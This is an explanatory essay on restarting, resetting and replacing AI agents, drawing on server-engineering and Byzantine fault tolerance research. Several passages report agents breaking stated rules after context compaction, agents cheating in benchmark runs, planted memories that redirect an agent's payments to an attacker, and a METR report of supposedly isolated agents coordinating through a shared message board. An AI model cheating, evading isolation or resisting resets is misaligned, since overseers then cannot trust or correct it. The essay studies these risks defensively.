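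Losing a rule does harm only if the agent would otherwise have followed it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this with nine short scenarios and seven models. Each scenario stated a rule early on, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and later included a request that would break it. With the rule still in the context, no model broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of cases. When the rule was never stated, they took the forbidden action in 47% of cases, so compaction removed most of the rule's effect.

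Violations depended almost entirely on whether the summary still contained the rule, as judged by a separate model. The agents never broke the rule in the 90 cases where it had survived, but they broke it in 38% of the 315 cases where it was missing. Changing which model wrote the summary had a similarly large effect. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

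Violations rose by 50 points for company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms that models learn in training, such as not leaking a secret key. Neither compaction nor a reset changes the weights, so norms stored there survive, and so do bad dispositions.

The 30% figure comes from summaries kept deliberately short. When Chen varied the length limit, the violation rate was 7% with 300 words and 28% with 15. Salle's team used longer, more realistic tasks and did not find the same harm. The agents that cheated in their runs began before the first compaction, so a forgotten rule can't have started the cheating.

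The remedy is to keep rules outside the process, as web developers do with configuration. In Chen's test, a rule in the system message, which the harness never compacts, stayed fully effective. For rules from other sources, Chen had the harness keep a copy and insert it word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero, and the agents still carried out 99% of the permitted requests. This method works only for rules that someone can state in a sentence.

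A reset can be safer than compaction in this respect, because a fresh session starts from the original instructions. But it loses anything the user added along the way unless the harness has saved it. A handoff written by the old session is also a summary, so it will probably leave out the same kinds of rule, though neither team tested one.

### What a reset can't undo

Choosing what an agent remembers after a restart does not undo what it has already done. If it has copied the original program into its submission, restoring the rule against copying does not remove the copy. The island experiment avoided this problem by restoring the island every hour along with the session. One agent threw its ring into the sea, and the ring was back at the next reset. Outside a simulation, the ring would still have been missing, and the agent might have had no record of where it went.

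Clearing the context can make matters worse, because the context may contain the only record of an action. Suppose an agent has to refund 40 customers and the harness resets it after it has refunded 25. If its notes were last updated after the 22nd refund, the next instance will refund three customers twice.

Saving the notes more often narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The harness can record "about to pay number 23" before the payment and "paid" after it, but if the session crashes in between, the new instance cannot determine from the notes whether the payment went through. The crash-only rule about repeatable requests solves this. The harness gives each refund a unique number, and the payment service ignores any request whose number it has already processed. The new instance can then safely repeat any payment that may not have gone through.

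Some actions need a second action to reverse their effects. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed dividing a long database job into steps, each with a compensating step that the system runs if the job is abandoned. Cancelling a hotel booking compensates for making it, perhaps with a fee. An email that someone has read has no such step, and the best the operator can do is send a correction. It therefore makes sense to require approval before an action that has no compensating step, instead of relying on a later reset.

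An agent may also leave behind a scheduled job, a background process or an access key that it created for itself. Leases help here too. If the harness issues keys that expire after an hour and ties background processes to the session, both end even when nobody remembers they exist.

### Everything, reviewed notes, or only the task

An operator can give a fresh instance the full record of earlier sessions, a checked selection from that record, or only the task description.

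Giving the agent its full history works well when the record fits easily in the context and the model is strong, as the 94% and 97% scores in AgingBench show. When the record is larger, the agent has to search it, and similar or outdated entries make the right one harder to find. The agent also inherits every old mistake. Saving the full history to a file that the agent may consult uses less context, but Salle's team found no benefit from it in any of their benchmarks, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score at reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The archive is still worth keeping for people who investigate failures, even if the agent doesn't read all of it.

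Starting from the task description alone removes all false beliefs, including any planted by an attacker. But the agent has to learn everything again, which on the island meant placing 3.5 objects instead of 10.3. A coding agent may lose less, because the code and its tests are on disk and a new instance can read them. This option suits short, mostly unrelated tasks, and work where a wrong assumption would do more harm than spending an hour relearning.

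For long projects, reviewed notes are probably the best choice, because unreviewed notes accumulate errors much as a program with a memory leak accumulates unreleased memory. Suppose an agent writes five notes per session and 2% of them are wrong. After 30 sessions without deletions, it has 150 notes, of which three are false on average. If a review at each reset removes half of the false notes, their average number never rises above 0.2. This assumes that the reviewer is as likely to catch a false note they missed before as a new one. But they may miss a belief such as "jumping is useless" every time if they only read it and don't try to jump.

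A useful review of an agent's notes tests their claims against the actual environment. This is easier if each note records how the agent learned something and how to check it again, for example by including the command that failed. Notes that something is impossible deserve the most suspicion, because an agent that trusts them won't gather evidence against them. Notes could also have leases, so that a claim about how a tool behaves expires after a set number of sessions unless an agent has confirmed it since. Rules from the user should never expire, and they belong with the instructions, where the agent can't edit them.

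The review should delete or correct individual entries rather than have a model rewrite the whole file, even though a full rewrite is simpler. In AgingBench, memory systems that repeatedly rewrote their contents lost 56 to 97% of their facts with gpt-6-luna, while most that kept separate items lost none.

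## What is gained by replacing a system instead of repairing it?

Repairing an agent's notes one entry at a time fixes only the errors that someone finds. Server engineers had the same problem with machines they maintained by hand, and some began to replace servers instead. Replacing a server removes even the changes nobody knows about, and the team runs the same version it tested. But small fixes take longer, and the team has to keep important data somewhere else. Much of an AI agent can be rebuilt in the same way, although the operator usually rents the model from a company that can change or withdraw it.

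### From snowflakes to immutable servers

In *Snowflake Servers*, Martin Fowler (2012) described how a server that people have patched and adjusted by hand for years becomes as individual as a snowflake. The server is hard to reproduce if its hardware fails, and testers have to use a machine that differs from the one in production. Upgrading one program unexpectedly breaks another, and nobody is sure which settings matter and which came with the machine. Fowler thought these problems were one reason important software often runs on ancient operating systems.

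*Phoenix Server* (2012) recommends destroying servers at regular intervals and rebuilding them from scratch. It describes an imagined certification test in which an assessor attacks an operations team's machines with a baseball bat and times how long the team takes to get everything running again.

Engineers may still change a phoenix server between rebuilds. Morris argued in *Immutable Server* (2013) that they shouldn't, because any change to a running system introduces risk. Ten days later Chad Fowler, the technical head of the company behind the to-do app Wunderlist, described in *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code* (2013) how old servers "grow warts". Someone edits a configuration file at night to end an outage and means to record the change later. Scheduled jobs appear that are essential but known to only one person. Eventually the team is equally afraid to change the server and to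 replace it. O'Reilly's *An introduction to immutable infrastructure* credits Fowler with coining the term "immutable infrastructure".

### Why configuration tools leave some drift

Tools such as Puppet and Chef seem to solve the problem without replacing anything. An engineer writes a specification of how the server should be set up, and the tool reapplies it on a schedule. If someone has edited a file that the specification covers, the tool reverts the edit.

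Morris's *Configuration Synchronization* (2013) explains why servers drift even when a configuration tool manages them. The tool manages only what someone has specified, and specifying a whole server is impractical because every item takes work to write and test, and items can interact. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs. By Morris's rule of thumb, teams specify the 5 to 20% of a server that matters most and leave the rest at its defaults. Many software packages are installed only because another package needs them, and their versions can change without notice. Unwanted items are even harder to manage, because the tool removes only those on its list and nobody can list everything that shouldn't be on a server.

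Suppose an engineer ends an outage by editing the billing program's settings and adding a nightly job that deletes old files from a folder. Within the hour, the configuration tool restores the settings but leaves the job, because the specification doesn't mention it. Months later, the team starts keeping billing records in that folder, and the job deletes them on that one server. A server started from a fresh image would not have had the job.

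The image has to be clean, though. Copying a snowflake server's disk preserves its mistakes, as Martin Fowler warned, so engineers build images from a written specification. They can still use Puppet or Chef, but only during the build.

### One change under each regime

Suppose a shop has twelve web servers and wants them to wait 10 seconds for the payment service instead of 30. To patch them, an engineer logs in to each one, edits a file and restarts the program, which takes perhaps a quarter of an hour. One server is switched off that day and keeps the old value. On another, the engineer types 100 instead of 10. If nobody updates the specification used to build new servers, those servers will also wait 30 seconds.

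Replacing the servers takes more steps:

1. The engineer changes the value in the specification, which is in version control, so the team has a record of who changed what.
2. A build tool starts a temporary server, applies the specification and saves the result as image 42.
3. Automated tests start a server from image 42 and check, among other things, what happens when the payment service is slow.
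4. The team starts twelve servers from image 42. The few settings that differ between servers come from outside the image.
5. A load balancer, which distributes visitors among the servers, moves traffic to the new ones, perhaps after a canary release.
6. The team deletes the old servers once they have finished their last requests, but keeps image 41.

A specification can produce different servers in March and June if the packages it downloads have changed in between. Building the image once avoids this, because every server then starts with exactly the software that was tested.

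If image 42 causes trouble, the team can roll back by starting servers from image 41, whereas undoing a hand edit depends on someone remembering the old value. In InfoQ's *Virtual Panel on Immutable Infrastructure*, Mitchell Hashimoto, founder of the toolmaker HashiCorp, said that such rollbacks had saved his company from serious problems a few times. Rollbacks work best between neighbouring versions, and they don't restore data that the newer version has already altered.

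### The costs, and how good the evidence is

A one-line change now needs a build, a test run and twelve new servers. Mark Burgess, the founder of the configuration tool CFEngine, asked on the same panel whether anyone would buy a new car because of a flat tyre. Chad Fowler conceded that a hot fix was faster and described a compromise for emergencies, in which an engineer may fix a server by hand but that server is then marked for replacement. His team had done this but had not yet automated it.

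Replacement also deletes whatever the old server had stored, so it suits stateless servers best. In *Rethinking building on the cloud*, the consultancy Thoughtworks describes sending logs to a central server and giving each service a permanent network name so that other servers can find it after a replacement. In return, its engineers no longer needed separate tests for upgrading old servers and building new ones.

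Hashimoto warned that a team that is slow to replace its old servers may end up running several image versions at once, with servers that differ more from each other than if it had updated them with a configuration tool.

Burgess's most serious objection was that an image determines only how a server starts, while its later state depends on everything that happens to it. This is true, and even a server started from a well-tested image can leak memory. He also objected that discarding a broken server discards evidence. Hashimoto replied that a new copy will probably fail in the same way, which makes the fault easier to reproduce. His reply works for faults in the image but less well for faults that take weeks to develop. Chad Fowler accepted that these slower faults might become almost invisible if servers live for less than a day, and added that "maybe that's OK."

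Most of this evidence is practitioners' testimony, and some of the practitioners had products to sell. Hashimoto's company makes a tool for building images, and Burgess's makes a tool for the rival approach. O'Reilly wrote its introduction with a vendor, Luminal, and promised fewer failures without giving figures. Chad Fowler based his post on four months of experience. Stitch Fix's *Embracing Immutable Server Pattern Deployment on AWS* (2016) explains that the company wanted a low-risk, repeatable way for a team to deploy its own programs, which is a reason for adopting the method rather than a result. Hashimoto gives the most concrete result, reporting that his team replaced every server behind its Vagrant Cloud service without noticeable downtime, though some requests took longer than usual.

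None of these accounts compares failure rates before and after the switch, so they don't establish that replacement leads to fewer outages. That claim is plausible, given that system administration caused more of Tandem's failures than software did in Gray's data, but the size of the benefit is unknown. The claim about drift doesn't need such a comparison, because it follows from how the tools work.

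### A wrong rule about refunds

For an agent, patching means correcting it mid-conversation or editing its memory. Replacement means starting a new instance from a numbered release, which specifies the instructions, the tools, the harness, the sandbox image and the exact model name.

Suppose a shop lets its AI support agent refund orders up to 30 days after delivery. During a postal strike, a manager tells the agent to refund one order after 52 days, and it writes in its notes, "Refunds are allowed for 60 days." Because of that note, it later pays refunds it shouldn't.

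The operator first tells the agent that the limit is 30 days. This may fix the current session, but the note still lists 60, so the next session starts with the wrong rule. She then corrects the note, but she doesn't know that the agent has also saved a reply template promising customers 60 days, or that another instance has copied the rule into its own notes. She can correct only the errors she knows to look for, just as a configuration tool can correct only the settings it is set up to check.

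To replace the agent, she first fixes the cause of the problem. The instructions didn't explain how to treat an exception, so she adds that an exception covers one order only and needs a manager's approval. Then she writes test cases: an order delivered 29 days ago, one delivered 31 days ago, and a customer who mentions that a friend got a refund after 52 days. When the new release passes, the harness sends new conversations to new instances, which start without the old notes and templates. Until the release passes, she can switch off the refund tool in the old instances and have a person handle refunds.

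She could also change the refund tool so that it rejects any order older than 30 days unless a manager has approved it. This is more dependable than an instruction because ordinary code enforces the limit whatever the agent does. The tool is part of the release, so the tests cover it too.

Small fixes are easier to release for an agent than for a server, because a new instruction needs no disk image and a new session starts quickly. Most of the delay comes from testing. Chad Fowler's compromise also works for agents. In an emergency, the operator can correct an agent by hand, and the harness can mark that session to end at the next pause. Someone still has to add the correction to the instructions before then, or it will be lost when the session ends.

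### Knowledge the operator wants to keep

Starting without the old notes also loses any useful ones, such as a note that one courier marks parcels as delivered a day early. Replacing a server can likewise lose essential jobs that nobody recorded, as Chad Fowler describes, so the team has to find them and add them to the specification. An agent's operator can do the same by moving reviewed notes into a versioned knowledge file that every new instance reads. But unlike a web server, which isn't supposed to learn from its visitors, an agent may learn something worth keeping every day, and a full release for each lesson would be slow.

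Hashimoto divided a server into layers, treating the operating system and the application as separate fixed components, each with its own version. In the same way, an agent's knowledge file could have its own version number and a shorter set of tests, so that it can change daily while the tools and the model stay the same.

### Identical copies that behave differently

Two servers started from the same image will usually handle a request the same way, but two instances of the same agent release may not. OpenAI's *Model optimization* warns developers that a language model's output is non-deterministic. A release that breaks the refund rule once in 20 attempts has a 60% chance of passing ten trials in a row. Replacement still ensures that the tested configuration is the one that runs, but a passed test gives less assurance about how an agent will behave than it would for a server.

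Developers used to reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects it.

### What a pinned model name guarantees

Pinning a model means naming one exact version of it in the release. A name does not always make clear whether it is pinned. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated version of that model, while the similar-looking "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a pinned version. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a pinned name. It may still change the software around the model, including the safety classifiers and the code that picks each word, and it acknowledges that this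 occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. So a release can behave slightly differently than it did when it passed its tests, even if the operator has changed nothing.

A provider can also redirect a fixed model name to a different model. In July 2026, Google told developers that its stable models "usually don't change" and gave gemini-3.5-flash as an example. On 8 October, less than five months after releasing that model, Google began sending requests for it to gemini-3.6-flash. The same day, it redirected gemini-3.7-flash, which was eight weeks old, to gemini-3.8-flash.

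| Provider | Minimum notice before retirement | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | They fail |
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | The standard interface rejects them |
| Google | 2 weeks for previews | Some fail, and others go to a newer model |

For refunds, a failed request is probably safer than a redirected one. The failure stops the agent and the operator notices, whereas a redirected request keeps the agent running on a model that the operator may never have tested.

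Model retirement also limits how long a team can roll back to an earlier agent release. A team that owns its server images can keep an old one for years. An agent release that uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 stops working on Anthropic's own platform on 30 November 2026, and one that uses GPT-5 stops working on 11 December, 16 months after the date in the model's version name. OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests through the old and new models before switching, which they can do only while both are available. Operators who run an open-weight model on their own machines avoid these deadlines because they have their own copy of the weights.

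The provider controls even more when it supplies the whole agent. On 17 September 2026, Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent with different built-in tools. The new version edits a file by replacing a range of lines, whereas the old one rewrote the whole file. Developers whose own code carried out the agent's tool calls had to adapt that code, and Google shut down the old version 18 days after the release.

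Instructions, by contrast, are moving back under the operator's control at OpenAI, which is ending its prompt storage service on 30 November 2026 and telling developers to move their prompts into their application code. One version control system can then track the instructions, tools and model name together.

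## What if the bad state was put there on purpose?

Models of software aging assume that failures are accidental. But an intruder can keep a compromised machine working normally for months and break back in after a restart. Security researchers have studied this case separately since the early 1990s. Their main defense is to restart machines on a schedule, even when they look healthy, while keeping enough uncompromised machines running to supply a correct copy of the data. This is harder for AI agents because an agent inherits notes that an attacker may have influenced, and copies of the same agent tend to be vulnerable to the same attacks.

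### An intruder who moves between machines

*How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) models what researchers now call a mobile adversary, which spreads through a network like a virus. In every round, the adversary infects some machines, and the defenders detect and clean infected ones at the same rate. The adversary therefore holds only a limited fraction of the machines at any moment, but may have held every one by the end. The paper shows that the network can still compute correct results if it has enough redundancy.

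Scheduled restarts can help against such an adversary even if the hazard rate is constant. The age-replacement formula gives the opposite answer because it assumes that the operator notices and repairs each failure, whereas a quiet break-in lasts until something ends it. Suppose intruders break into each of four servers once every 100 days on average, independently and unnoticed. Without restarts, they take about 58 days on average to hold two servers at once. If a daily restart cleans each server, break-ins are just as likely but end within a day. Intruders then hold a given server only about 0.5% of the time, and take about four and a half years on average to hold two at once.

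### Proactive recovery, step by step

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 2002) describes a system built on this principle. It runs a service on several machines, called replicas, which hold the same data and carry out the same requests in the same order. Some replicas may have Byzantine faults, meaning that they may do anything, including sending different false messages to different machines. To tolerate f faulty replicas, the system needs 3f + 1 replicas in total.

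A system of four replicas can tolerate one faulty replica. A client accepts an answer once two replicas have sent it, since at most one of them can be faulty. Three of the four replicas have to agree on the order of requests. Any two groups of three share at least two members, so at least one non-faulty replica belongs to both groups and won't approve two conflicting orders.

Ostrovsky and Yung relied on detection keeping pace with infection. Castro and Liskov dropped that assumption, because a captured replica may behave properly until the attacker has captured enough others. Their system recovers every replica in turn, whether or not anyone suspects it:

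1. A watchdog timer interrupts the replica and hands control to a small recovery monitor in read-only memory. An attacker can't change the timer's rate without physical access to the machine.
2. The monitor saves the replica's data to disk and reboots it. It checks the operating system and the program against a digest, a short fingerprint of the correct code, which is also in read-only memory. If they don't match, it fetches correct code from the other replicas.
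3. The replica discards its old keys and sends out new ones, signed by a security chip that never reveals its private key. Otherwise an attacker who had copied the old keys could impersonate the other machines. Those machines also change their keys when they process its recovery request.
4. It asks the others how far they have got in the numbered sequence of requests, works out a limit from their replies and deletes any entries in its log beyond that limit.
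5. It checks its data against the others' digests. The data form a tree of 4-kilobyte pages, with a digest for every branch, so the replica follows only the branches that differ and fetches only the pages it needs.

The replica keeps its data during recovery, unlike a server replaced from an image. Most replicas are healthy when recovery starts, and wiping a healthy one while an intruder controlled another would leave the system with two faulty replicas instead of one.

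### The window of vulnerability

The window of vulnerability is the period within which no more than f replicas may fail. Its length is

T_v = 2T_k + T_r

T_k is the longest time between two changes of keys, and T_r is the longest time from a replica's failure to the end of its recovery. Key changes matter because a replica discards messages from unfinished work when it changes its keys. Until then, it may count a false message from a replica that has since recovered together with one from a replica that an intruder captured later.

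Castro and Liskov's earlier paper, *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, measured how short the window could be on a file server with four replicas and a workload that imitated software development. Keys changed every 15 seconds, which adds half a minute to the timer period. Only one replica recovered at a time, so the timer period had to be at least four times as long as a recovery.

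| Data and reboot time | Longest recovery | Timer period | Window | Slowdown from recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 MB, 30-second reboot | 43 seconds | 3.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 16% |
| 1 GB, 30-second reboot | 144 seconds | 10 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 2% |
| 205 MB, 1-second reboot | 13 seconds | 1 minute | 1.5 minutes | 27% |

With the larger data set, checking and fetching data took 107 of the 144 seconds, so an intruder can stay longer when a replica has more data to check.

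These tests measured the overhead of frequent recovery but not how many attacks it stops, since nobody attacked the system. The replicas also slept for 1 or 30 seconds instead of rebooting, and software took the place of the timer, the chip and the read-only memory. The case for security depends on a proof that holds only if those parts work as described.

The first row of the table has four replicas, here called A, B, C and D. Suppose an intruder captures A just after it has recovered and holds it until its next recovery ends, three and a half minutes later. If the intruder then captures B at minute five, the system is still safe, because A is clean and its old messages no longer count. An intruder could capture one replica about every four minutes for a whole day, about 360 captures in all, without getting a client to accept a false answer. But if the intruder captures B at minute two,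 A and B can send a client the same false answer, and the client will accept it.

### An identical copy has the same hole

The four-server calculation assumed independent break-ins, which is a poor assumption for identical replicas. If a certain message reliably takes over one replica, an attacker can send it to all four within a second. No recovery schedule is fast enough to prevent that, and each replica comes back with the same vulnerability. Castro and Liskov accept that replication helps little when failures are strongly correlated. They expect proactive recovery without diversity to help against aging, bugs that occur irregularly, and attacks that take longer than the window.

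One remedy is to run different operating systems, or independently written versions of the same service, under different administrators. That works only where such versions exist, and someone has to maintain them all. In *Proactive Obfuscation*, Roeder and Schneider generate the differences automatically. Their method transforms the program into versions that do the same job but differ internally, and periodically restarts each server with a fresh one. An attack that depends on finding something at a particular memory address may work on one version but only crash the next. The versions are likely to share fewer vulnerabilities, though a flaw in the program's intended behaviour, such as a missing password check, would survive any transformation that preserves that behaviour. Roeder and Schneider used the method in a firewall and a storage service.

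Recovery and diversity also reinforce each other. Given enough time, an attacker may work out how a version differs, but restarting with a new version makes that knowledge useless. Castro and Liskov had suggested this combination for the same reason.

The protection can greatly reduce throughput. *n-m-Variant Systems* (2019) describes a prototype that protects MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, with an adjustable level of resistance. MediaWiki lost 65% of its throughput at a setting meant to withstand a sophisticated attacker for 108 seconds, and 83% at one meant to last 12 days. Most of the loss occurs even at the weaker setting, and extending the protection 9,600-fold only roughly halves the remaining throughput.

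### The intruder may delay the recovery

*Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery* (Sousa, Bessani and colleagues) points out that a captured replica may be able to delay its own recovery, for example by slowing its clock. *Proactive Resilience through Architectural Hybridization* (Sousa, Neves and Veríssimo, 2006) gives the more general reason, which is that without a guarantee of how long each step takes, nobody can be sure that a system will finish its work before too many replicas have failed.

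Castro and Liskov's hardware timer deals with the slow clock, but guarantees only that recovery starts on time. An attacker can still prolong recovery by flooding the network, and they concede that they can't limit the window of vulnerability during such an attack. Their replicas time one another's recoveries and alert an administrator if one takes too long. The administrator can then block incoming requests and finish the recovery over a private network. This interrupts the service, but an attacker able to block recovery could have interrupted it anyway.

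Sousa and colleagues give the recovery system its own trusted part of every machine, such as a small tamper-proof module, with a reliable clock and a separate network. They also let replicas trigger early recovery of a misbehaving replica. This takes reports from f + 1 replicas, so with f = 1, two replicas have to report a third. If one report were enough, a compromised replica could repeatedly force healthy ones to reboot. The timer is still needed because replicas can report only an intruder who does something noticeable.

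### Recovery takes replicas out of service

While one of four replicas is rebooting, an intruder who controls another can stop answering. That leaves two honest replicas, but the protocol needs three, so the service stalls until the reboot ends, though it gives no wrong answers.

Sousa and colleagues require at least 3f + 2k + 1 replicas to keep such a service running with f faulty replicas and k recovering at once. For one faulty and one recovering replica, that means six instead of four. If each recovery takes 43 seconds, as in Castro and Liskov's first test, a full round takes at least 4.3 minutes with six replicas, compared with 2.9 with four. Sousa and colleagues also reserve time slots for accused replicas, which doubles the six-replica round to at least 8.6 minutes. Keeping the service running during recoveries therefore gives an undetected intruder more time before its replica is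 recovered.

### Planted memories

When an agent reloads its notes after a reset, a planted memory comes back with them, just as an honest mistake does. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden in Memory* that false memories planted in one session persisted into later conversations and changed what assistants did there. When a separate program managed the memory, the full attack succeeded in 41 to 74% of their tests of conversational behaviour. Models differed greatly in what they stored. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the planted memories, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 aimed at an agent's actions.

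Deleting the planted entry may not be enough. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks of this kind, treats the memory after each session as a product of the previous memory and everything that happened in the session. If the agent has merged the planted entry into other entries or drawn conclusions from it, deleting the original leaves those entries and conclusions in place.

### What a secure agent reset would need

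The proactive-recovery systems suggest four conditions for resetting an agent that an attacker may control. These conditions are inferences, because Castro and Liskov's proof covers deterministic programs and their tests involved file servers.

Something outside the agent has to trigger the reset, and the agent must have no way to stop or postpone it. The reset should follow a fixed timer, because an agent under an attacker's influence may never reach a natural pause. The timer should run on a machine or account that the agent can't access, because an agent with administrator rights on the computer that runs its harness could change the timer or switch it off.

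The new instance also needs a clean source, and an image provides one only if the agent can't alter it or the specification behind it. Castro and Liskov's solution would be easy to adapt. The files can stay in ordinary storage if the harness checks them against a digest that the agent can't change. The harness should also revoke every password and access key the old session held, because an attacker who has copied one could still use it after the session ends.

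Someone or something has to check the inherited notes, and this is much harder than checking a replica's data. Honest replicas hold identical data, so comparing them reveals a wrong page, but each agent's notes are its own. Reading the notes carefully may not help either. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books flights and retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while another looks routine but directs the payment details to an attacker.

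To find which memory caused a harmful action, Pan and colleagues return the agent to its state just before the action, neutralise one memory and let the agent continue. If the harmful action disappears, they attribute it to that memory. Each memory needs its own replay, which is too slow while a user waits, so they run replays in advance and train a smaller model on them to estimate the risk. No user is waiting during a planned reset, so the harness could run the full replays on a few typical tasks. The replays would still miss a memory that causes harm only in a situation the tasks don't include. They could also miss two planted memories with the same effect, because the harmful action would still happen when only one of them was neutralised.

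Finally, the operator needs an independent copy to compare with. A fresh instance without the notes, preferably running on a different model, would be better than a second copy with them. Two agents rarely write the same text, so the harness should compare decisions, such as which account a payment goes to, and flag any difference for a person to review. A different model is only partly independent. The results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that models can differ in which attacks work on them, but Kimi-K2.6, from another company, stored up to 95% of the memories planted in it.

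### A message board that outlives the agents

METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had been sharing a message board. Resetting any one agent would have left the board intact. A new instance that found the board could pick up the old plan within minutes, even with an empty context, no notes and a new sandbox.

The board probably also changes the best order for resets. Castro and Liskov recover replicas one at a time so that the others can keep the service running and supply correct data. But if agents can pass bad instructions to one another, staggering the resets always leaves an affected agent to pass them on to the newly cleaned ones. It would be safer to stop all the agents, close or clear the board, and only then start new ones. The operator should copy the board first, since it may be the only record of which agents took part. The operator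 also has to know that the board exists, and an inventory of each agent's own notes and files might not reveal it.

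## How can one tell that a restart has worked?

After a restart, a program may answer requests normally and still contain the fault the restart was meant to clear. The restart has worked if the bad state is gone, the state the program needs is present, the program behaves well now, and it does not degrade again as it did before. Engineers test servers with health checks, canary releases, waiting periods and long load tests. All of these have equivalents for AI agents, but operators learn less from them, because ruling out a rare error takes hundreds of runs and newer models can often distinguish a test from real work.

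| Check | For a server | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The bad state is gone | Memory use is back at its starting level | The agent no longer makes the old error on the task that exposed it |
| The needed state is present | Readiness check | Tasks that depend on inherited facts |
| It behaves well now | Canary release with a control group | The same tasks, given to the old instance, the new one and a control |
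| It does not degrade as before | Waiting period and soak test | The same tasks again after many turns |

A server can pass one check and fail another. In the earlier leak example, a restart returns memory use to 1 gigabyte, but memory use starts to climb again with the next damaged record. If the operator has only restarted the old version, the climb is expected, and the operator can use its speed to estimate when the next restart is due. If the operator has installed a fix, the climb means that the fix failed.

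### Health checks

Kubernetes runs containers across many machines, and its *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes three kinds of health check for them. The startup check delays the other two until the program has finished loading. If a container fails its readiness check, Kubernetes leaves it running but stops sending it requests. If it fails its liveness check, Kubernetes restarts it. By default, Kubernetes runs each check every 10 seconds and acts after three failures in a row, so a frozen program keeps running for about half a minute before Kubernetes restarts it.

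Readiness and liveness checks should often cover different things. If a shop's database goes down, its web servers can't serve customers, but restarting them wouldn't help. Kubernetes therefore suggests that the readiness check include the services a program depends on and that the liveness check cover only the program itself.

Passing these checks is weak evidence that a restart has worked. When Kubernetes tests a program by requesting a web page, it checks only the status code, so an online shop that listed every price as zero would pass. It also counts a redirect to another host as a success, and it treats a container with no checks as healthy.

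An agent's harness can run a similar readiness check before it gives the agent any work, confirming that the model replies, the tools respond, the notes have loaded and the access keys are valid. An agent would pass this check even if its notes contained the false claim "database is read-only".

### Canary releases and the control group

Engineers check whether a program behaves well by comparing it with another copy doing the same work. In a canary release, a small share of the traffic goes to the new version and the rest goes to the old one, which serves as the control. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of its requests. If the canary gets 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. That overall rate may look like ordinary noise, so the team has to record errors separately for each version.

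Google warns against replacing everything at once and comparing the results before and after, because so much else changes over time. If a new version were released on a Monday, for example, its results would be compared with those from weekend traffic. Operators also tend to restart a system when it is doing unusually badly, so it would probably do better afterwards even if the restart had no effect. To check for this, an operator can pick some of the troubled sessions at random, leave them running without a restart, and see whether they recover too.

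Comparison with a control group can also fail if both versions share a database, because a faulty canary may damage the control's data and make the two look equally bad. Google therefore recommends setting fixed limits on errors as well as comparing the versions. Agents that share notes or a message board would have the same problem.

There is little public evidence on how many failures canary releases prevent. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. Davidovich works at Waze, a navigation company.

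### Waiting periods and rollback

Some faults take hours to show, so Amazon releases software in stages and waits after each one. Clare Liguori, an engineer at the company, describes the process in an article that its cloud business, AWS (2021), submitted to the US standards agency NIST. A typical release goes first to a single machine or container, which handles at most 10% of the requests in its area, and the system then waits at least an hour. It waits at least 12 hours after the release has reached the first region, and two to four hours after each later group of regions. The whole process takes four or five business days.

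Throughout the wait, the system monitors error rates, response times and processor use, and automatically returns to the previous version if an alarm goes off. The rollback has often started before an engineer responds. One faulty machine barely affects the totals, so it has its own alarms.

Waiting for a set time is not enough if the program has nothing to do in that time. AWS therefore also waits for a minimum amount of work, such as 100 requests to a particular function. Google says a canary should last at least as long as one unit of work. If an agent's tasks take four hours, an hour's wait can't show whether it finishes them properly.

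A rollback is safe only if the old version can work with whatever the new version has left behind. According to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, Amazon prepares for this before every release. For an agent, rolling back a reset means resuming the old session, which the harness can do if it has kept a copy. But the old context describes the work as it stood before the reset, so the harness has to add a record of what the new instance has done since, or the old instance may repeat that work.

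### Soak tests

The leaking server would pass a 12-hour wait because it would lose only about 430 megabytes in that time, far too little to cause errors. To find such faults, engineers run a soak test, in which they keep a program under steady load for days and look for trends in its memory use and speed.

Two recent experiments applied soak tests to programs written by language models. The programs were ordinary web services, not agents. *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (Santos, Andrade and Natella, 2025) reports on four JavaScript programs written by a code-generation service: an image converter, a credit card password manager, a process monitor and a tool that checks whether other services are online. All four passed their functional tests. The researchers then ran each under load for 50 hours on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Memory use rose in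 all four, by about 1.5 gigabytes in the password manager.

*Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to three programming languages, each with a different code generator. The researchers ran each of the 12 resulting programs for 48 hours and found significant memory growth in 11. They also tested three human-written programs that did similar jobs. The table gives the growth in megabytes per hour.

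| Program | JavaScript | Python | Rust | Python, written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image converter | 4.4 | 3.7 | 0.4 (not significant) | 8.2 |
| Password manager | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 | not tested |
| Process monitor | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Service checker | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

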